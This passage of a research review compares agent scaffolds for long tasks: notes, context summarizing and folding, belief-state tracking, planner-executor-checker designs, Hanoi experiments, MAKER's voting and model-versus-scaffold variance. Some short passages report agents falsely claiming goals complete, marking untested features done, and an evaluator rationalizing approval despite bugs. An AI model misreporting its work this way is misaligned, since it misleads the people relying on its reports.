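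- Write review inspects a change to the database before it takes effect. Removing it cost 13.5 points on airline tasks but only 0.7 on retail tasks, which could be chance.
- The truth guard looks for false claims that a goal is complete. It rejected 172 such claims, yet removing it made no measurable difference in either set of tasks.
- A termination rule controls when the conversation may end. Removing it had no measurable effect on airline tasks, and the researchers did not test it on retail tasks.

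The retail result for the status board is the best evidence in these studies that a record itself can help, because the other mechanisms stayed in place. It also casts doubt on how much verification mattered there. In a related test on retail tasks, removing the checkers did not change the success rate. On airline tasks, the review before each change helped more than the visible list. The truth guard may have added so little because it acts after the agent has changed the database.

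Wu and colleagues' main result combines a bank of notes with advice from a stronger model. Averaged over all tasks, the notes added almost nothing to the advice. When the researchers removed the notes but let Opus 4.6 keep advising Sonnet 4.5 from the latest messages, success on τ²-bench was 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full design in the same set of comparisons. The notes did make the gains more even, because advice alone lowered the airline score from 68% to 62% while raising telecom from 55.3% to 66.7%.

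A fairer test of memory used Opus 4.6 as both the acting model and the memory agent. With memory, it solved two more of the 85 tasks on Terminal-Bench and about seven more of the 278 on τ²-bench than without it. Even in this test, the version with memory made extra model calls at every step, and the researchers did not compare it with an agent that used the same amount of computation differently.

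Yu and colleagues compared retrying with and without memory revision on a newer version of Terminal-Bench. The plain agent solved 30 of 87 tasks in one attempt. With up to four attempts, an agent that revised its memory after each failure solved 53, and one whose memory stayed unchanged solved 51. Almost all of the apparent benefit of learning from failures therefore came from the extra attempts.

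The scratchpad experiment has the opposite problem. Khanal and colleagues gave both scaffolds the same limits on steps and tokens, so taking notes left the agents less room for other work. This is a sensible way to test whether notes are worth that tradeoff, but it doesn't show whether the notes contained useful information that an agent with more steps could have turned into a better result.

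## Experiments that summarize the context or retrieve from a store

Notes and lists of goals add text to an agent's prompt. An agent that works for hundreds of steps also needs a way to remove text it can do without. If the model chooses what to remove, the agent may be limited by the model's judgment instead of its memory.

### Four ways to shorten a prompt

The simplest method is deletion. In preliminary measurements for *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a coding scaffold. Their deletion method keeps the ten latest outputs and replaces each older one with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The model's reasoning and commands stay in the prompt. A less selective version, often called FIFO (first in, first out), deletes whole turns and keeps only the most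 recent ones.

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested a version of summarizing in which, once 31 turns have accumulated, the scaffold has a model condense the oldest 21 and keeps the last ten word for word. Each later summary covers the previous summary and the turns since then, so an early detail stays in the context only if every summary includes it.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes folding, in which an agent summarizes each subtask when it finishes. The agent calls a "branch" tool to work on the subtask in a separate stretch of conversation, then calls "return" with a short message about the outcome. The scaffold removes the steps in between, so the main conversation keeps only that message from the subtask. In one search task, folding four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000. An earlier system, HiAgent, similarly keeps the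 full history of the current subgoal and a summary of each finished one.

The fourth method is retrieval from a searchable store. PACE combines retrieval with summarizing. It cuts the history into chunks and shows each one in full, as a detailed summary, as a brief summary or as a placeholder, depending on the chunk's predicted relevance to the next action.

A hypothetical example shows how each method can fail. An agent is moving an online shop to new software. At step 8, it opens a settings file and sees that the old shop stores prices in cents. At step 30, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary, and the model writes that it has exported 4,200 products with names, prices and stock levels, but doesn't mention that the prices are in cents. At step 48, the agent writes the import script and lists a $19.99 kettle at $1,999, without getting an error message.

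Deletion would also have removed the contents of the settings file, but it would have kept the command that opened the file and any remark in the model's reasoning that prices were in cents. With folding, that fact survives only if the model put it in the return message. A searchable store would still hold the file, but at step 48 the agent has no particular reason to look for it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *ACON* that losing a single detail, such as a file path, can derail an entire task.

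### Deletion compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared deleting context with summarizing it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Model | Full history | Old outputs deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
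| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Each figure is uncertain by 3 to 4 points either way. Only the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning clearly changed, and both methods lowered it. In most cases, both also cut the cost by more than half. Stronger models didn't consistently gain more, since summaries left the best agent's score about the same and lowered the second best agent's by nine points. Old outputs probably matter little in this kind of work because the agent can open a file again.

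Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a similar pattern on AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps and can look up again anything they have forgotten. The model MiniMax-M3 both acted and wrote the summaries. With context limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, keeping only the latest turns worked as well as summarizing or slightly better. Summarizing was clearly better only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where agents succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with only the latest turns. Neither method did as well as keeping the full history.

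Tighter limits also made the agents less reliable. The gap widened between the share of tasks they solved in at least one of two runs and the share they solved in both, so they became inconsistent on some tasks they used to solve every time. The effect was larger on longer tasks.

Min and colleagues tested the effect of summaries by stopping runs at fixed points and changing only the context. Just before the last step of a task, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent correctly moved to finish in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary. It did so in 77.2% when it had the latest turns instead, and in 66.6% when it had the full history. Agents with summaries often kept working after the task was done.

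Another test measured how far the agent's choice of next action strayed from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.149 when the scaffold kept recent events word for word, 0.233 when it merged them into the summary and 0.289 when it left them out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the influence the events had in their original form. Right after a summary, the apps also rejected about 11 more calls per 100 first actions, and agents repeated more of their earlier lookups.

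The agent seems to have lost track of where it was in the task. Missing facts can't fully explain the failure, because the agent could retrieve any fact from the apps. Min and colleagues could not fully separate failures caused by details the summary left out from failures to use details it contained. The second kind would resemble the failure of the agents that repeated steps their own ledger listed as DONE.

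### Learning what to keep

Better instructions for the summarizer recover much of the loss. ACON, a method developed by Kang and colleagues, improves these instructions automatically. It runs the same tasks with and without summaries and selects those where the agent succeeded with the full history but failed with the summary. Another model compares the two versions of the context, suggests what the summary should have kept and rewrites the instructions. A further round shortens the summaries by identifying which information the agent used in successful runs.

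The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed when GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the summarizer.

| What the agent saw | All 168 tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.0 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 39.7 |
| Latest turns only | 45.8 | 84.2 | 39.6 | 15.9 |
| Similar past turns, found by search | 27.4 | 61.4 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Summaries with general instructions | 43.5 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 23.8 |
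| Summaries with ACON's instructions | 56.5 | 86.0 | 56.2 | 30.2 |

Overall, the agent did as well with ACON as with the full history, and its longest prompt was about a quarter shorter. With ACON, it solved seven more of the easy and medium tasks but six fewer of the 63 hard ones, which tend to take more steps. Chance may have played a part in such small differences, but they fit Min and colleagues' finding that compression does more damage on longer tasks.

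Summarizing well did not require a strong model. Kang and colleagues trained smaller models, such as Qwen3-8B, to imitate GPT-4.1's summaries, and GPT-4.1 kept over 95% of its performance when it used their summaries instead of its own. Weaker agents also gained more than stronger ones. Qwen3-14B, trained on GPT-4.1's successful runs, rose from 25.6% to 33.9% on AppWorld with summaries, while GPT-4.1's score stayed about the same. Kang and colleagues think that long histories distract small models more. If so, the summaries did relieve a limit of the weaker model, though GPT-4.1 had provided both the runs that the agent was trained on and the summaries that the summarizer learned to imitate.

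Min and colleagues refined the summarizing instructions differently. At each summary, they restarted the agent from the same point, once with the summary and once without it, and counted the extra blocked or repeated actions. Instructions tuned this way on MiniMax-M3 also worked for Kimi-K2.7-Code, which then did slightly better than with its full history. At least part of the summarizing problem therefore comes from the prompt, which a developer can fix without changing the model.

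Folding depends more on the acting model, which has to decide when to start a subtask, when to stop and what to report. Sun and colleagues tested the same model, Seed-OSS-36B, with folding, with summaries and with a full history of up to 327,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long searches, the untrained model answered 42.0% of them correctly with folding, 38.6% with summaries and 47.8% with the full history. When folding, it often left bulky searches in the main conversation, or finished a subtask and then started the next one in the same branch.

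After the same reinforcement learning, agents scored 56.7% with folding, 52.7% with summaries and 54.0% with the full history. Training that also penalized the two bad habits raised the folding agent's score to 62.0%. The test had only 150 questions, so the lead of 56.7% over 54.0% is four questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the best folding agent scored 58.0% and the trained full-history agent scored 57.4%.

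A model therefore has to learn to fold, and an agent that folds badly does worse than one that keeps everything. Each summary also changes what the agent sees later, so the situations it learns from keep shifting as its summaries change, which makes the training hard to get right (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *FoldAct*). Folding did not make up for a weaker model either. GPT-5, with its full, unfolded history, answered 79.3% of the same questions.

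### Who writes the store and who searches it

Searching for similar past turns did worst in Kang and colleagues' comparison. A turn that resembles the current query isn't necessarily recent, so the agent may see an old step and miss the one it just took. *ActiveMem* describes a related problem, in which an agent booking a flight retrieves steps from an earlier hotel booking because the two look alike.

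ActiveMem trains a small separate controller to arrange past experience as a tree and choose a branch, while the main model stays unchanged. The controller raised a three-billion-parameter model's success on simulated household tasks from 19.0% to 73.3%, compared with 33% to 41% for three conventional stores. But it also raised the model's score on school math problems, which don't require a record of earlier work, from 47.6% to 90.4%. The controller passes learned signals to the model instead of text, so much of the gain probably comes from training the system to solve tasks rather than from better memory.

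In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) used progressively smaller models to build a memory store, while GPT-4o-mini always used the store to answer questions about a long history. The effect on accuracy depended on the memory system's design. GraphRAG, which records people, things and the relations between them, stayed at about 47% to 48% accuracy even when a 1.7-billion-parameter model built the store. Three other systems lost accuracy gradually. MIRIX, which requires correctly formatted tool calls, failed completely with the smallest model.

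Ordinary keyword search, which builds its index without a language model, had the highest average accuracy of the ten systems tested, at 55.8%. Mem0, in which a model rewrites conversations as short facts, averaged 26.8%. Many of the questions favor exact matches, which suits keyword search, and its lead shrank or disappeared in the harder categories. Still, the comparison suggests that having a model select facts in advance can hurt more than it helps, because unexpected questions may need details that remain only in the original text.

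### Searching at every step

Scaffolds often search a store once per turn, when a request arrives. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), Khan and Lipizzi let agents read from and write to a store at every reasoning step. A store running inside the agent's program returns results in about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 110 for a distant cloud database. They argue that a store this fast can become "extended working memory" if the agent consults it routinely. They take their conditions from Clark and Chalmers's account of Otto's notebook.

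Their test of speed used 24 security alerts, half of them rewordings of earlier ones. The model could see only its last four exchanges. Before each investigation, the scaffold checked the store to see whether the agent had already done it, but lookups were limited to a total of 100 milliseconds for every six alerts. With the fast store, the agent repeated none of the 12 duplicates. It repeated an average of about 1.5 with 15 milliseconds added to each lookup, and 7.2 with 110 milliseconds added, because no lookup could then finish within the limit.

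Speed mattered only because slow checks were not made. The store returned the same correct answers at every speed, and a limit of 500 milliseconds would have left time for about four slow lookups per group. The result matters to designers who must keep delays short, but it is weak evidence about whether models use memory well.

In the second experiment, recall depended on the content of the store. A user planning a trip stated five requirements early on, such as being vegetarian, and asked the agent to list them after they had dropped out of its context. Without tools for saving and searching records, four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, recalled none of the five. With the tools, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. Each model wrote and searched its own records. The smallest model had the highest average, so stronger models did not gain more from the tools.

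The store kept every record, but the agents saved the same requirement up to four times in different words because they could no longer see that they had saved it. They then searched once and received at most eight records, with duplicates taking some of the places. When Khan and Lipizzi had the scaffold silently reject near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. In one of the two remaining failures, the model had never saved the missing requirement.

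Telling the agent to repeat all the requirements in every reply was even simpler, and it scored a perfect 5.0 with every model. But over 25 turns it cost more than the store, and the cost would grow with the number of facts.

Khan and Lipizzi don't count the trip store as extended working memory, since the agents read it only once. They use the term only for the alert experiment, in which the scaffold checked the store before every investigation. There, the scaffold kept track of past investigations for the model, but the model still had to identify the machine and the alert type correctly, because the scaffold's comparisons used what the model wrote.

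### Keeping an estimate of the current situation

All these methods give the agent some version of its past, from which it has to work out the present. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold called PoS that keeps a belief state, an estimate of the current situation based on everything observed so far. The belief state might include that a mug is on the table and the microwave is closed, with a confidence level and the evidence for each. It also lists what the agent still has to find out or do.

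The model chooses each action from this record and then updates it. A checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and the model corrects them. If recent updates show no progress, the scaffold prompts the agent to try something else. A single model does all of this, and a single model also did the summarizing and selection in the rival methods.

On LOCA-Bench, a set of 525 office and data tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 43.6% with its full history, 56.4% with PoS, 49.9% with ACON, 24.6% with HiAgent and 17.3% with PACE. HiAgent and PACE also did far worse than the full history with two other models on these tasks, but both beat it on household tasks. Luo and colleagues did not test the rival methods at their best. They ran ACON without its tuned instructions, which had made a large difference in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and rebuilt PACE from its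 published description because they could not get the code.

The table compares the full history with PoS, in percent, on all four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| Office and data tasks (LOCA-Bench) | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
| Diagnosing computer failures (RCA-100) | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
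| Diagnosing patients (ClinDiag) | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

The weakest model gained the most on the household and office tasks, though the strongest had little room to improve on the household tasks. The three models gained about equally on the two kinds of diagnosis. They ranked in the same order with PoS as with the plain scaffold on every set of tasks, but three models are only weak evidence that this holds generally.

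The gains depended on the consistency checks. When Luo and colleagues removed the checks but kept the record, the LOCA-Bench scores fell to 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7%, about the same as with the full history or slightly lower. PoS also does much more computation than the full-history agent. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it used about five times as many tokens on the computer failures, and no rival method received the same amount of extra computation.

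On LOCA-Bench, PoS's success rate stayed roughly stable as the material grew from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, and at the longest setting it was 10.7 to 16 points ahead of the best alternative. On the computer failures, when PoS corrected the type of fault, the full-history agent had usually found the faulty component but misjudged what was wrong with it, so organizing the evidence evidently helped the models interpret it.

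Other limits remained. With PoS, all three models succeeded on only 36% to 41% of one group of LOCA-Bench tasks, which involve changes such as updating a shop's stock. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of carrying out a change with the tools, even when the agent knows which change to make. In the clinical cases, the agent made many wrong diagnoses after receiving the right information, because the model lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. A test of medical knowledge would probably predict those failures better than a test of working memory.

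## Scaffolds that separate planning from execution

PoS, the scaffold that keeps an estimate of the current situation, uses one model to choose every action and to update and correct the estimate. Other scaffolds divide this work among a planner, an executor and a checker, which decides whether each result is acceptable. Ordinary program code can do some of this work.

### How the parts divide a task

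In the example of the 300 invoices, the planner might write a procedure: find the matching order, compare the amounts and flag any difference above $10. The executor receives this procedure with a single invoice and returns a verdict, such as "$14 too high". The checker confirms that the order exists and recalculates the difference. Program code supplies the invoices one at a time, stores the verdicts and adds up the flagged amounts, so no model has to track which invoice comes next or keep a running total.

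How much state tracking moves into code depends on the executor. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a range of designs. At one end, a simple loop in code calls a fixed function for each step of the plan. At the other, a full agent works on one item of the plan by itself. Such an agent has its own growing history. The executor defined in *As Expected?* (2026) chooses its next action from the request, the latest observation and a context that includes past actions and their results. Such an executor can lose track within one item of the plan, much as an agent without a planner can lose track of the whole task.

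A checker can also maintain the record. In *DeReAct* (2026), one component reasons about what to do, and a separate stage approves each action. Another component then rebuilds the description of the situation from what the environment returned, leaving out unconfirmed reasoning. This component accepts a final answer only if the description supports it. Yu and colleagues' list of goals worked on a similar principle.

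None of this protects against a bad plan. If the plan leaves out the credit notes that suppliers sometimes issue, the executor can follow it perfectly on all 300 invoices and still get the wrong total.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The Towers of Hanoi is a useful test because its solution is a simple procedure that takes many steps. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

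In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was near zero on larger puzzles. Close to that point, they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had room for more. When the prompt included the solution procedure, the models still failed at about the same size. Their difficulty was therefore at least partly in carrying out the procedure, which requires knowing where every disk is.

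Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models were hitting limits on output length. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, but this doesn't explain their wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

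Another objection concerned tools. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in nearly all of a small number of trials. Running such a program moves all the state tracking into code. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to know whether models could work through the steps themselves, which a test with tools would not show. So for an agent that can run code, the failure matters mainly in tasks that no short program can do.

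Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, included cases with no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to smaller cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs of travelers, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with some much smaller versions that have few solutions. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

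The same researchers divided the Towers of Hanoi into stages by asking Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

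In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a program track the disks instead of the model. The model requested one move at a time, and the program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles with this setup than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck cycling through positions they had already visited, although the prompt contained all their earlier moves. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain. An accurate record of the disks was not enough, because the model still had to choose good moves.

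### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Their scaffold, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a two-part procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place.

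The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the program copies both into the next prompt. It discards the rest of the reply so that old reasoning and mistakes don't accumulate.

The program carries the position from call to call, but the model still updates it. MAKER thus turns one task with a million changes into a million tasks with one change each. In Hou and colleagues' puzzles about points, single changes were much easier for models without scaffolding. The error rate per move also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, so larger puzzles required more moves but not harder ones.

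The table compares what the scaffold supplied in each experiment.

| Experiment | Was the procedure supplied? | Where were the disk positions kept? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | No | In the model's own work | Collapse began at 7 or 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, with the procedure | Yes | In the model's own work | Collapse at about the same size |
| Su and colleagues | No | In a program | Collapse on smaller puzzles than without the program |
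| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | In a program, using the model's updates | Solved with 20 disks |

The experiments used different models, so the comparison can't show exactly how much each feature contributed. It does suggest that a model needs both a procedure and a record of the disks. Even the two together would not have been enough for 20 disks, because GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong and would probably have made a mistake within about 700 moves. MAKER used voting to get past this limit.

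### The arithmetic of voting

For every move, MAKER collects several answers from the model and accepts the first one to get *k* votes ahead of all the others. Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, so the chance that voting selects the correct move is

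$$P_{\text{move}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance of getting all *s* moves right is this number multiplied by itself *s* times.

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. With *p* = 0.999, the chance of accepting a wrong move is then about one in a billion, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is 99.9%. With a lead of two, the chance of completing them all would be 35%, and with a single answer per move it would be practically zero.

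The next table uses their formulas to show what less accurate models would need for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead required | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | Not applicable |

This is the closest any of these designs comes to the strong version of decoupling. A model that gets 90% of moves right can finish the puzzle about as reliably as one that gets 99.9% right, though the cost differs. But in the worst case, when the wrong answers are all the same, a model that gets fewer than 50% of moves right becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer as votes are added. When the wrong answers differ, the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

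The steps also have to be small. If a model is 99% accurate per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the expected cost of solving the puzzle. Asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, because hardly any answer would be entirely correct.

Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times, so most errors were not repeated. But a single bad position can make a million-move task fail. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In some of the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If it had made that mistake most of the time, the wrong move would have won the vote.

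To reduce shared errors, MAKER discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, which often contained confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Finally, someone has to know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure and deliberately tested only whether the model could carry it out. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had the model propose ways to split each problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step toward automatic planning, but arithmetic has well-known ways to split a problem and an exact answer for each part. The researchers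 leave open which important tasks can't be divided this way.

### Anthropic's scaffolds for long coding jobs

Building an application requires many decisions that no one has written down in advance. According to a summary of Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, coding agents failed in several ways when each session began without memory of the last. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway. Others saw progress from earlier sessions and declared the whole project finished, or marked features complete without testing them end to end.

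Anthropic's remedy was the scaffold with a feature list, a progress file and a version history. Each new session began by reading the progress file. According to AI Engineer, the team stored the feature list as structured data because models were less likely to overwrite structured data than ordinary formatted text. The files preserve the project's state between sessions, but the model still has to judge whether a feature works before changing its status.

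In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described the later scaffold, with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The engineer gave this scaffold and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's program looked convincing, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a game that worked, although one level had a wall the player couldn't get past. The scaffold's run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. The engineer tested only this one request and judged the results by using the programs, and the single agent did not get a comparable budget for checking and repairing its work.

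The evaluator was unreliable at first. It found real bugs, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. This was easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Part of the scaffold's success therefore came from the engineer's own judgment about what counts as a fault, which was written into the evaluator's prompt.

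The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. During this work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was likely to need less support and so gave the engineer another reason to simplify.

| Part of the scaffold | The problem it addressed | What changed with newer models |
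|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished too early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| Separate stages for each feature | The generator lost coherence on long jobs | Removed with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without them |
| Evaluator after every stage | The generator left bugs and unfinished features | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6, and unnecessary for easier jobs |
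| Planner | The generator built too little when it started from a short request | Kept |

Opus 4.6 still needed checking on harder jobs. The engineer used the simplified scaffold to build a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In its second round of feedback, it found that the recording button switched on and off but captured no sound.

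In these accounts, the parts that newer models made unnecessary had mostly helped the agent stay on course during a long session. The planner, which decides what to build, and the evaluator, which decides whether it works, remained useful. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the models' developer reported on only a few of its own projects, without repeated runs.

Other Anthropic material suggests that dividing the work still helps. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, recommends having a separate judge check the builder's work against a goal. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 2.8% higher than the best single agent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, when it could hand parts of a search to helpers with fresh context windows. The model decides when to divide the task.

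### Planning for open-ended questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared planning scaffolds with a plain agent loop under more controlled conditions. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. The first was the plain loop. In the second, called plan-first, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third had a planner, an actor that worked on each subtask and a rater that reviewed progress. The same model filled every role, with its reasoning mode off.

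The benefits varied greatly between models. On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 22 and 19 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained only 6 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. These figures exclude attempts that a software fault interrupted, all by Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gain for Opus from 28 points to 14.

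The plain loop also had a web browser instead of the planning scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor, so some of the gains may not come from planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and neither was better for every model. Gemini answered 86% of the harder questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold and 75% with the rater. Haiku did clearly worse with the plan-first scaffold on the easier questions, answering 23% correctly.

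Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached files, where the order of operations matters. The results did not support this, although there were only 16 such questions. On the harder questions, agents in the planning scaffolds recovered from tool errors more often. In attempts with a tool error, they reached a correct answer 57% of the time with a rater and 51% with the plan-first scaffold, compared with 38% in the plain loop.

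A plan can also make individual steps more reliable without making the agent more successful. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compares a plain loop with a scaffold that verifies a plan before carrying it out. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the scaffold scored 0.94 for how reliably the steps could be executed, while the plain loop scored 0.48. Yet the plain loop had the highest final success rate, at 69%.

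A step can be valid even if the task doesn't need it. In MAKER, the procedure guarantees that every correct move brings the puzzle closer to its solution, so making each move reliable is enough. An agent answering an open question or designing an application has no such guarantee, so its success still depends on how well the model, or the person writing the instructions, chooses the steps.

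## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

To separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's, researchers use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. They can then compare how much the score changes when they swap the model with how much it changes when they swap the scaffold. They can also see whether a planner or a notes file helps one model as much as another, and whether the stronger model stays ahead, which an experiment on a single model can't show.

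### Splitting up the differences in score

Suppose three models run in three scaffolds with these invented success rates, in percent.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Scaffold Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| Model B | 39 | 44 | 49 |
| Model C | 41 | 46 | 51 |

The models average 42, 44 and 46, and the scaffolds shift every model's score by −5, 0 and +5 points. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is about 2.7 for the models and 16.7 for the scaffolds. The models therefore account for 14% of the total variance of 19.3, and the scaffolds account for 86%.

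Real scaffolds help some models more than others, and real agents score differently when they repeat the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, allow for both by writing each score as a sum:

$$y_{msr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{msr}$$

*μ* is the overall average score, *α* is how far model *m*'s average lies above or below it, and *β* is the same for scaffold *s*. The combination effect *γ* is the part of a model-scaffold pair's average that those three terms don't explain, and *ε* is how far a single run *r* is from the pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, the variances of *α*, *β*, *γ* and *ε* add up to the total variance in scores, so each accounts for a definite share of it.

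The model can still matter when the scaffold's share is large. In the invented table, model C beats B and B beats A in all three scaffolds, so testing the models in any one scaffold would predict their order in the other two. The order changes between scaffolds only if the combination effects are large compared with the differences between models. The strong version of the decoupling claim requires models of very different quality to score about the same when they share a scaffold.

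### Evidence that the scaffold matters more

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold acts as the controller of a feedback loop. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each pair of model and scaffold. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
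| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance in scores averaged 18.48 squared points across scaffolds with the same model and 2.37 across models with the same scaffold, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include effects specific to particular combinations of model and scaffold. When these are separated out, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance, the model 3% and the combination 9%, though these shares include some random variation between runs.

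They also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one extra success in 200 attempts.

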